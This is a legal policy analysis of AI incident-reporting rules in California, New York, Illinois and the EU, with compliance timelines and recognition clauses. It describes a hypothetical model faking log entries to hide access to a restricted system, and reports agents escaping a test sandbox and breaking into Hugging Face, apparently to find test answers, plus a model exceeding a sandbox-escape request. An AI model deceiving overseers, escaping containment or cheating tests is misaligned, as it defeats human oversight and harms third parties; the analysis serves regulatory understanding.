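California's reporting period starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. The law does not specify whether that means discovering the event or realising that it meets the legal definition. If a company found false entries in a log on Monday and its lawyers classified them as an incident the following Monday, the deadline would be a week later under the second reading.

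Illinois leaves less room for delay because its deadline runs from when the developer learns the relevant facts, so a company cannot gain time by postponing its decision about what they mean. The New York State Senate's text gives two starting points, a determination or a reasonable belief, without specifying which one prevails. It is safer to count from whichever comes first, because a developer's argument for waiting until its own formal determination would leave the words about reasonable belief with no effect.

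The EU deadline depends instead on when the developer connects the incident to its own model. Suppose a power company announces on 1 May that an AI agent has shut down part of its grid, and a developer traces the agent to its own model on 9 May. The two days run from 9 May, or from when the developer first had good reason to suspect the connection, if that was earlier.

Under all these rules, a company that monitors its models badly learns of incidents later and so gets a later deadline. The Code partly offsets this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report incidents. The state laws only require a framework to describe how the developer identifies incidents.

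### Case 1: stolen weights and no injuries

Suppose an imaginary company that has signed the EU Code and operates in all three states discovers a theft in June 2027.

| Hour | Date and time | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday 4 June, 18:00 | An alarm reports an unusually large download. | The company investigates. |
| 3 | Friday 4 June, 21:00 | An engineer finds that someone used a former contractor's password to copy a frontier model's weights. | The EU's five days begin. |
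| 20 | Saturday 5 June, 14:00 | The company confirms that the copy is on an outside server. Nobody appears to have used it. | No state report is due. |
| 123 | Wednesday 9 June, 21:00 | | The first EU report is due. |

The AI Office therefore learns of the theft within five days, but the states may never learn of it. Their weight-theft category doesn't cover it because nobody has died or been injured, and their deception category doesn't apply because the model did not deceive anyone.

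This would change if somebody used the stolen model to hurt people. Suppose that at hour 336, on Friday 18 June at 18:00, police tell the company that criminals used the model to attack a hospital's computers and a patient died as a result. The theft has now arguably resulted in a death, which starts the state clocks:

- **Hour 360:** if other patients are still in danger, the company must have told a suitable authority.
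- **Hour 384:** the company must report to the AI Office if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital. Otherwise it has ten days, because of the death.
- **Hour 408:** the New York and Illinois reports are due.
- **Hour 696:** the California report is due, on Saturday 3 July.

### Case 2: a model that deceives its developer

In September 2027, the same company is using an unreleased frontier model to maintain its own software. Nobody is testing the model for deception.

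| Hour | Date and time | Event or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday 13 September, 09:00 | An employee notices that the monitoring system shows no activity from the model, although it has worked all night. |
| 10 | Monday 13 September, 19:00 | Engineers find that the model wrote false log entries to hide its access to a restricted system. |
| 30 | Tuesday 14 September, 15:00 | They learn that this access would have let the model turn off the company's safeguards against biological misuse. |
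| 54 | Wednesday 15 September, 15:00 | The safety committee decides that this is a critical safety incident. |
| 82 | Thursday 16 September, 19:00 | New York and Illinois reports are due, if the discovery of the false entries started the clock. |
| 102 | Friday 17 September, 15:00 | They are due, if the discovery about the safeguards started it. |
| 126 | Saturday 18 September, 15:00 | The New York report is due, if the committee's decision started the clock. |
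| 390 | Wednesday 29 September, 15:00 | The California report is due, counting from hour 30. |

All three states require a report if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Until hour 30, the company probably had no reasonable belief that the deception met this standard. But an attorney general could argue that a model hiding its access to a restricted system was already enough to support that belief at hour 10, so the company should report by hour 82.

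In the EU, the company may not have to report at all, since the Code's categories do not include deception without harm. The AI Office could argue that the model's unauthorised access was a serious cybersecurity breach, in which case the first report would be due at hour 130. The company could reply that it was a near miss, which the Code defines as a case where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories report near misses only as background to a serious incident. The discovery might still undermine the company's risk assessment and force it to update its Model Report.

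### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) dates the attack to 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

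It is only partly known whom OpenAI told. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED's account of the statement does not name these authorities, so they may or may not have included California's Office of Emergency Services or the EU's AI Office. OpenAI says it also notified the affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

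California's was the only state reporting duty in force at the time, and it may not have applied. Nobody is known to have been injured, which leaves only the deception category. Arnold and Llerena go through its conditions:

- **Deception of the developer:** the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, without hiding anything.
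- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour:** this condition is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk:** this is the hardest condition to meet, because the financial harm was limited and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could raise the risk.

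The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion better fits an earlier case, in which an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, escaped from a closed system in April after a researcher asked it to try. Even then, the model went beyond the request by finding a way to reach the wider internet.

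The break-in fits the EU Code much more easily, because the Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI had signed the Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol was not just an internal model. If OpenAI realised on 16 July that its models were involved, its first report was due on 21 July, the day it told the public. The AI Office could not yet have fined OpenAI for reporting late, because the Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

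The case also shows how much depends on when the clock starts. According to the complaint from the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. If staff had seen and understood those signs, a clock based on reasonable belief could have started before the attack. If the signs were in logs that nobody read, OpenAI could argue that it had not yet "learned" of the loss of control.

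*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked in August for a stronger SB 53, including monitoring for such incidents during development.

### One procedure for every deadline

A company can meet all these deadlines with a single procedure:

1. Record when staff first notice a problem and what they learn afterwards.
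2. Start the clock at the first reasonable suspicion that one of the company's models is involved.
3. Compare the event with the state and EU lists together.
4. If lives are in danger, tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.
5. Within 48 hours, send a core report to every regime under which the event might be reportable.
6. Send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

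The 48-hour limit comes from the EU's two-day deadline for critical infrastructure, which is shorter than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The company should count weekends, because the Code sets these deadlines in days, not the business days it uses elsewhere. On this schedule, the company would send its first report at hour 51 in the theft case and hour 58 in the deception case.

The EU requires the updates and the final report. The states allow amended reports but don't require them, so the company can send the states the same updates when something important changes. The Code also requires the company to keep its records of the incident for at least five years.

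The states ask for so little information that the EU's list can serve as the basis for the form. On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting incidents involving models with systemic risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

| Part of the report | Who requires it |
|---|---|
| Date of the incident | All; the EU wants start and end dates |
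| Short description | All; the EU wants the chain of events |
| Why it is a critical safety incident | States |
| Whether it involved internal use | State forms |
| Model involved, and evidence of its role | EU |
| Harm and victims | EU |
| The company's response, and what it recommends that authorities do | EU |
| Root cause, and any related patterns such as near misses | EU, in later reports |

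For the deception case, the core description could be:

> On 13 September 2027, we found that a frontier model we use internally had written false log entries to hide its access to a restricted system. We have shut the model down and removed its access. We know of no harm. We are still investigating what the model could have done.

In its reports to the states, the company would add that the model could have used the access to turn off safeguards against biological misuse. If it also reported to the AI Office as a precaution, it would explain why the access might be a serious cybersecurity breach.

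### The cost of reporting early

Some early reports will be wrong. Suppose a company has 20 alarms in a year. After 48 hours of investigation, five still look serious, and two of those turn out to be real incidents. If the company immediately reported every alarm to all five offices (one each in California, New York and the EU, and two in Illinois), it would file 100 reports, including 90 about false alarms. If it investigated for 48 hours first, it would file 25 reports, including 15 about false alarms. The company should therefore start counting the deadline early but use most of the time to investigate before it files.

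Early reports also take up the time of the engineers trying to stop the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest starting with a simple notice if a fast report would interfere with that work, then giving a thorough report once the incident is over or when officials ask for one. The EU Code comes close to this by letting a signatory record in its first report that it does not yet have some information. The state forms are short enough to serve as a first notice, but no state requires a detailed report afterwards. Even if OpenAI had been required to report the July break-in to California, it would not have had to explain how well it had secured the test environment or how it detected the escape.

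Companies may also worry that a report will be used against them. The Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* expresses doubt that this will hold in practice. New York's and Illinois's acts contain no such statement. The states' ban on misleading statements should not apply to an honest, reasonable report that turns out to be wrong, but a company should still separate what it knows from what it suspects in its report.

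Sending every report to every regulator could also expose some reports to public records requests. The states exempt reports of critical safety incidents from these requests. But if a company voluntarily told California about a theft that injured nobody, someone could argue that the exemption doesn't cover the report because the theft was not a critical safety incident. The company should use the widest definition to decide what to investigate, but file in a state only if the event could plausibly meet that state's definition. It can still warn the police about a theft.

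### Confidentiality and sharing between agencies

The public will mostly see incident reports as anonymous totals. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary from January 2027, according to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack. New York's summaries start in 2028, and Illinois's start by 2029.

State officials have different powers to pass reports on:

| State | Who may receive an incident report | Safeguard |
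|---|---|---|
| California | Legislature, governor, federal government and appropriate state agencies | Officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, security and public safety |
| New York | Other governmental entities, at DIGIT's discretion | DIGIT may consider the same risks |
| Illinois | General Assembly, governor, federal government and appropriate state agencies | Officials must "strongly consider" the same risks |

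New York's wording is broad enough to include other states. In California and Illinois, "state agencies" probably means the state's own agencies, so officials there may be unable to send reports to New York.

Narayan proposes sharing reports through the financial regulators' platform. New York could do this without new legislation, because the act already lets DIGIT pass on incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. Using the platform would also save the states the cost of building a secure system.

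A shared platform would not remove the legal limits on what California and Illinois can send, or ensure that reports stay confidential in the states that receive them. New York exempts reports from public records requests under its own law, so a state that received one would need its own exemption. California's exemption covers reports that developers submit to its Office of Emergency Services, but it may not cover a copy sent by New York. States would need to settle how to protect shared reports before using the platform for sensitive ones.

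Officials would gain little from sharing reports of an incident that the developer has already reported to all three states. They would gain more from sharing the summaries of internal use, which could reveal worrying behaviour that never becomes a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that prevent officials from sharing these summaries, especially with the federal government, which has more expertise in national security.

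Sharing information between the EU and the United States could fill a larger gap, because the AI Office will hear about thefts of model weights that haven't yet caused harm, and American states won't. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in countries with which they have confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, the AI Office could warn American officials about a stolen model before anyone used it in an attack.

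## When compliance with one regime counts under another

From January 2027, a developer may have to report a single incident to five offices in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. Developers would have less work if one report, or one framework, counted everywhere. Each of the three state laws has a deemed-compliance clause, which lets a developer comply by following federal rules instead. The clauses accept no other rules, and no suitable federal rule seems to exist yet.

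### Following a federal rule instead of a state one

All three clauses work in the same four steps:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets the conditions in the state law.
2. A developer declares to the agency that it intends to comply by following the designated document.
3. The state treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
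4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates state law.

A developer can withdraw its declaration and return to the state's own rules. If the federal document stops meeting the conditions, California and New York must revoke the designation and Illinois must update its guidance.

The fourth step gives states some power over federal standards. The law firm McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026) points out that the Illinois attorney general might be able to enforce federal requirements that the federal government declines to enforce. The same step can make voluntary federal guidance binding, because a developer that chose to follow a designated guidance document would break state law by departing from it.

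The clauses in the statutory texts from Counsel Stack, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly differ in how much they cover.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's role | "May" designate, by regulation | "May" designate, by regulation | "Shall" designate, on its website |
| State duties that a federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act, to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard |
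| Federal incident rules | Substantially equivalent or stricter | Substantially equivalent or stricter | Substantially equivalent or stricter |
| Federal approach to catastrophic risk | Must aim to assess, detect or mitigate it | The same | The same, in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act |
| Independent audits under the federal rule | Not needed | Not needed | Substantially equivalent or stricter |
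| Incident reports to the state | Not needed | Copies, sent when the federal authorities get theirs | Not needed |

Suppose a federal agency required developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, using the states' definition and keeping their 24-hour rule for imminent danger. California and New York could designate this rule because its 48-hour deadline is stricter than theirs, which are 15 days and 72 hours respectively. Illinois could designate it only if it also required audits.

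A developer that chose the federal rule and then reported an incident after 60 hours would violate the law in both California and New York, even though 60 hours is within both states' own deadlines. Choosing the federal rule would also save very little work. For an incident that every regime covers, it would add the federal agency to the five existing recipients and remove only California. The developer would still have to send New York a copy and file separate reports with Illinois's two offices and the EU's AI Office, so the total would stay at five. If the federal rule also met Illinois's conditions, the developer would report only to the federal agency, New York and the AI Office.

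A federal rule with a ten-day deadline could count as compliance in California but not in New York. It would be stricter than California's rule, but New York could hardly call ten days substantially equivalent to its own 72 hours.

### How far the Illinois clause reaches

Illinois treats a developer that follows a designated federal rule as complying with the state's act "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. On a broad reading, the developer could then stop following the rest of the act, including the duties to publish a framework and run an anonymous channel for whistleblowers. The conditions for designation mention neither publication nor whistleblowers, so a federal law that covers neither might qualify.

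On a narrow reading, the developer is excused only from duties that have a federal counterpart. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* supports this reading, describing the clause as a process for deciding when federal compliance satisfies "corresponding requirements" in the act. The narrow reading seems better because the broad one gives the words "to the extent that" little effect. A developer would be wise to keep its whistleblower channel running until the agency clarifies the point.

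The penalties are uncertain too. Illinois can fine a large developer for five kinds of failure, which concern required documents, misleading statements, audits, incident reports and the developer's own framework. Suppose a designated federal law also required developers to let a government laboratory test each model before release. A developer that had chosen to follow that law and then skipped the test would violate the Illinois act, but none of the five categories clearly covers that failure. The attorney general might therefore be unable to seek a fine for the violation.

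### No designations so far

The word "shall" in the Illinois clause does not guarantee that the agency will designate a federal document. The agency can designate only a document that meets all the conditions, and Morrison Foerster describes its duty as designating "any" that do.

In July 2026, McDonald Hopkins described the federal requirements as ones that would count "should they be enacted". No state appears to have designated any since. California's clause has been in force since January 2026, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page directs developers to the state's own reporting portal. Reporting duties in New York and Illinois begin in January 2027, so a designation there would not yet replace anything.

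California and New York could use their clauses without an act of Congress. A federal agency could issue guidance on incident reporting, and either state could designate it. Illinois would have more difficulty because its clause applies only to a federal document that "requires" audits, and guidance usually only makes recommendations.

One company's agreement with a federal agency to test models would not qualify under any of the mandates, because it is not a law, regulation or guidance document.

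### The EU Code and other states' laws

None of the three clauses recognises the EU Code or another state's law. Duties under the New York and Illinois acts are "cumulative with any other duties or obligations" under other law, and California's SB 53 also preserves duties under other laws. A developer that failed to publish a framework in New York could not defend itself by showing that it had sent one to the EU's AI Office.

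These clauses make a developer's duties cumulative, but they do not require a separate document for each duty. New York and Illinois expressly accept a transparency report that is part of a larger document, such as a system card. A developer can therefore write one system card to meet EU requirements and use it in both states, provided it contains everything they require in a transparency report.

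A developer can also choose to bring the EU Code into its state framework. The first of the ten topics that a state framework must cover is how the developer uses international standards and industry best practice, and the developer could name the Code there. But if it wrote "we follow the EU Code when we assess biological risks", a state could try to penalise it for any departure from the Code on that subject, and the developer would get no relief from the state's own rules in return.

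### A state framework as proof in the EU

The EU does not treat compliance with American law as compliance with the AI Act, but a provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard can offer other evidence of compliance. Meta, for example, needs a framework to comply with California law and might want to use it as evidence in the EU.

For a company with a framework written to New York's standard, the gap analysis that the Commission suggests could look like this:

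| Article 55 duty | What the state framework supplies | What the company has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | Thresholds and tests for weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and loss of control | Manipulation, cyberattacks by people using the model as a tool, and any other systemic risks, with test results for each model |
| Reduce those risks | Safeguards for each threshold | Safeguards for the added risks, and reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable |
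| Secure the model | Protection of unreleased weights | Security of the physical infrastructure |
| Track and report serious incidents | A process for critical safety incidents | The wider range of EU incidents, reported to the AI Office without undue delay |

The company would also have to extend the framework to models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations, which the state laws do not cover.

A state framework would not prove compliance with EU law on its own, but it could serve as the main document in a larger submission. A company does not have to match every measure in the Code. For example, it might persuade the Commission that it can manage risk without forecasting when its models will reach the next risk tier. A clean record in California would prove little, because no state official approves a framework or checks it against EU law.

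### OpenAI's letter to California

In August 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom for much broader recognition. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, proposed that the state treat developers as compliant once they had done either of two things:

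- signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code;
- entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency.

OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code. It had also agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, evaluate its models for national security risks. The proposal would therefore have made OpenAI compliant in California without further action.

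Lehane argued that recognition would avoid duplicate and inconsistent rules and encourage developers to work with the bodies behind the Code and the federal agreements. He said those bodies could carry out reviews that "a state simply cannot do", such as tests that need sensitive information. He added that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if their American competitors faced inconsistent standards.

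The legislature did not adopt the proposal. The law that Newsom signed in September 2025 has only the narrow clause on federal incident reporting.

SB 53 took effect seven months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. If California had accepted a signature on the Code as compliance, as proposed, neither California nor the EU could have fined OpenAI during that time for breaking its framework. In those months, the Midas Project made its first allegation of a breach and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

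California's November 2026 lawsuit might still have gone ahead, because the proposal concerned the state's frontier AI rules and would not necessarily have protected OpenAI from the older laws cited in the complaint.

### Illinois SB 3444

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which proposed a different kind of recognition. It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". The bill defined these as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

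To earn this protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, publish a transparency report, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could also qualify in one of three other ways:

- It agreed to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU Code.
- It had an agreement that gave a federal agency access to its models for evaluation and let the government release information about models already on the market.
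- It complied with another state's substantially similar framework.

The EU and federal options also required the developer to have produced a safety protocol "in a manner substantially similar to this Act". The synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) record leaves out this condition, which makes the bill look as if a signature alone were enough.

The condition was still weak because it only required a signatory of the EU Code to have "produced" a protocol, whereas a developer using the ordinary route had to publish its protocol and follow it. Read literally, the bill would have protected a signatory that kept its protocol secret and ignored it. The bill also treated signatories as having complied with the whole subsection that contained the exception for recklessness, so a signatory that acted recklessly could have argued that it was still protected, though a court might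 have rejected that argument.

Under the option based on other states' laws, a developer that followed California's SB 53 would have gained protection from lawsuits in Illinois, even though SB 53 offers no such protection in California.

OpenAI testified in support of Illinois's SB 3444 in April. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. In *It's just a bill*, Miller (2026) reported that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing in May that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it offered a way to harmonise with emerging national standards. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, which became the Illinois law.

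SB 3444 never left committee. Senators extended its deadline three times, and on 22 May 2026 it went back to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go. Unless senators revive it, it will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

### How much work recognition would save

The best argument for recognition is that developers could spend less time on duplicate compliance and more on safety. It would save the most time on procedures that developers have to repeat. Engineers trying to contain an incident should not have to answer similar questions from several offices, and a second audit of the same tests would add little.

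Recognition would save much less on frameworks, because a developer can already publish its EU text in all three states and add what is missing. Most of the expense is in the safety work itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 that stronger security for training and testing its models had taken "substantial engineering work" and a meaningful amount of computing power. OpenAI would need both whichever regulator read its framework.

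OpenAI (2025) also argued that burdensome rules would hurt small companies, writing in its public summary of the letter that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". But the state framework duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The blogger nomadsvagabonds (2025) notes in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that a California committee raised the bill's threshold from $100 million to $500 million on 29 August, after OpenAI had sent its letter.

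The argument about expertise is stronger, but it supports less than OpenAI asked for. The blogger accepts that California should not run tests involving classified biological threats, but California's law doesn't require the state to run any. It requires developers to publish frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and the state can enforce those duties without access to classified information. California could encourage federal testing and keep all of these duties.

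### Objections to recognition

*The Safe Harbor Trap* wrongly attributes several sentences to OpenAI's letter, but its central objection doesn't depend on them. The paper distinguishes harmonisation, in which regulators align their definitions and paperwork but each can still enforce its own rules, from substitution, in which compliance with one regime replaces compliance with the other. OpenAI used "harmonizing" for a proposal that was mostly substitution.

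One objection to substitution is that signing a code isn't the same as complying with it. Lawmakers could deal with this by recognising only developers that follow the code, and by making any failure to do so a violation of state law, as the existing clauses do for federal rules. But a state would then have to prove a breach of the EU Code. A California court might have to decide whether a company's risk tiers were "appropriate" under a European text that the AI Office interprets differently. Federal rules are less of a problem because state courts are used to applying federal law.

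Another objection is that California's legislature has no say over changes to the Code. If the EU weakened the Code, it would also weaken the rules that California had agreed to accept. A state could avoid this by recognising only a dated version, such as the text of 10 July 2025. If the EU then changed the Code, a developer would have to follow the new version in Europe and the old one in California until the state reviewed the change. This would bring back some of the duplication. Revoking recognition automatically, as under the existing clauses, would protect the state better than accepting changes automatically, but developers could lose their recognised status at short notice.

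State officials and the public would also lose information if a state accepted the Code as it stands. They would get at most a public summary instead of the published framework, and the full text would stay with the AI Office.

New York's clause on federal incident reports suggests a solution, requiring the developer to send the state a copy of the EU version. The EU's confidentiality rule would not prevent this, because it does not restrict the developer. State officials might learn more than they do now, because the EU version has no redactions. The state would need staff to read it and an exemption from public records law to keep it confidential.

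### What "substantially equivalent" would mean for a framework

The state laws do not define "substantially equivalent." For incident reporting, an agency can compare deadlines and lists of reportable events. Frameworks are harder to compare because two developers can follow the same rules and write very different documents. An agency would have to judge whether the other regime gives the state and the public the same protections as its own law.

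| Does the other regime ... | EU Code | Another of the three state laws | Federal testing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| cover all the state's catastrophic risks? | Yes | Yes | Only the risks the agency tests |
| cover models that stay inside the company? | Partly | Yes | Depends on the agreement |
| require a public framework? | No, at most a summary | Yes | No |
| hold the developer to its own framework? | Yes, though a fine needs a breach of the AI Act | Yes | No |
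| give officials more than the public sees? | Yes, but only the AI Office | Yes, on incidents and internal use | Yes, but only the federal agency |

A federal testing agreement does not meet most of these criteria. The testing can show what a model can do, but the agreement does not govern how the company makes decisions or bind it to published promises. It would be better to treat the agreement as evidence for one topic in the state framework, the use of third parties to assess risk.

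The EU Code is stricter than the state laws on many points, including the safety margin and outside evaluation, but this doesn't make up for the missing public framework or the weaker coverage of internal models. An agency that weighed strengths against weaknesses might call the Code equivalent overall, even though the public could no longer read what the company had promised. The agency should apply each test separately and require the developer to fill any gap.

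Recognition would be easiest between states, but New York might reject a framework written to California's looser wording, and Illinois would still require its audit. If recognition meant that only one state could bring a case, the maximum penalty for a first breach would fall from $3 million across the three states to $1 million.

A clause that recognised parts of an EU framework could look like this:

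> A large frontier developer may describe its thresholds, safeguards and weight security by using the matching parts of a framework it has given to the EU AI Office under the code of practice of 10 July 2025. It must publish those parts, comply with them, and send the attorney general each update on the day the AI Office receives it. Failure to comply with those parts is a violation of this act.

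This clause would keep the public text, specify the version of the Code, and preserve the state's power to enforce. Internal use and incident response would remain under the state's own rules because the Code treats them differently.

The clause would change little in California, where the EU text should already be detailed enough on these topics. It would be more useful in New York, where the attorney general could otherwise argue that the same text is too general.

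## Whether lawmakers are converging on a strict or a weak common text

Recognition clauses would matter less if every regime required the same things. The three state laws share most of their wording. They are weaker than the bill California's legislature passed in 2024, mainly because none of them forbids developers from releasing a dangerous model. But state laws have grown stricter since 2025. New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California does, and Illinois also requires audits.

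### Five provisions in five texts

The table follows five provisions through the texts in order of date.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | SB 53 (September 2025) | RAISE Act as rewritten (March 2026) | Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train, and expensive fine-tuned versions | The same size and cost, plus distilled models costing over $5 million | Models above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
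| Ban on unreasonably risky deployment | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent, if the violation caused or threatened harm | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

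The next table gives the direction of each change.

| Provision | California, from SB 1047 to SB 53 | New York, from June 2025 to March 2026 | Illinois, compared with New York's rewritten act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mixed | Mixed | Same |
| Deployment ban | Weaker | Weaker | Same: none |
| Audits | Weaker | Same: none | Stricter |
| Incident deadline | Weaker | Same hours, but fewer reportable incidents | Same |
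| Penalties | Weaker | Weaker | Same |

California gave up the 72-hour deadline and the audit, but the deadline has since returned in New York and Illinois, and the audit in Illinois. No state has restored the deployment ban or the larger penalties. For a model that cost $500 million in computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $50 million, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million.

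### California drops the ban

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to have a way to shut a model down completely, and it would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August 2024, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024). Even so, experts told CSIS that committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

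In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then convened a working group, which in June 2025 recommended transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protections. The following month, Senator Scott Wiener used those recommendations to turn SB 53 into a transparency bill, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

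Wiener's July version required outside audits, but legislators removed them before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The final text also left Newsom's objection unresolved, since it still covers only the largest models.

The change in scope is mixed because SB 53 was broader than its predecessors in a few respects. It dropped the training-cost test, so it still covers a developer that trains a very large model cheaply. Legislators also added loss of control to the listed dangers and lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50.

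### New York rewrites its act

New York's June 2025 text kept the ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required that the developer's safeguards be "appropriate" and that the developer put named senior staff in charge of compliance. The March 2026 amendments replaced all of this with a text close to California's.

New York's law departs from California's in several places. It kept the 72-hour deadline, required developers to describe their practices "in detail", and added registration, fees and a rulemaking power. Under that power, the DIGIT office can consider further reporting and publication requirements, so New York's rules could become stricter without another legislative vote. The office probably could not restore the deployment ban this way, because the power covers disclosure and carrying out duties already in the act.

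The rewritten act keeps the 72-hour deadline but covers a much narrower range of incidents. According to Gluck's comparison, the incidents covered by the June 2025 text included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical controls, and a model acting without a user's request. These counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The rewritten act uses California's four categories, three of which require harm.

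The break-in at Hugging Face shows how this change weakened the law. Without the rewrite, the June 2025 text would have taken effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, and would have applied when OpenAI's agents escaped in July. OpenAI could have disputed whether the break-in raised the risk of 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but it could not have relied on the argument that its agents deceived nobody, which is its best defence under California's wording. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener now considers the narrower scope of SB 53 a mistake.

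### Illinois adds audits

The idea of an Illinois audit predates SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), which Representative Daniel Didech proposed in February 2025, would have required yearly audits and a public risk assessment every 90 days. That bill did not pass, but Didech later became the House sponsor of SB 315.

Illinois's SB 315 is the best evidence that a stricter text can win broad support. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists sponsors from both parties and records that the Senate passed the bill by 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026 and the House by 110 to 0 six days later.

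Legislators also made concessions. According to The X Radio, amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. They clarified who could serve as an auditor, protected companies' confidential information, moved a start date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. SB 315 did not restore the public risk assessments from Didech's first bill, and its regular summaries of internal use are confidential.

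### The CSIS comparison

The broadest study of whether these texts agree is CSIS's comparison of nine policies, which runs to June 2026. It covers six state bills: the four from California, New York and Illinois, plus pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three are the EU Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. CSIS compared the duties each one imposes, the companies and models it covers, and the harms it counts.

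CSIS found that the nine policies share the same four basic duties for governing a model but differ on whether those duties fall only on developers, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks count, and how much harm makes a risk catastrophic.

One possible explanation for the agreement is the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread because companies and other governments adopt them. CSIS considers this unlikely, partly because the first influential text was American. President Biden's October 2023 executive order used the threshold of 10^26 operations that the state laws still use, and the EU's negotiators also used the order as a benchmark.

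CSIS argues that the same people and companies took part everywhere. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the EU Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report Newsom commissioned. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI commented on most of the drafts.

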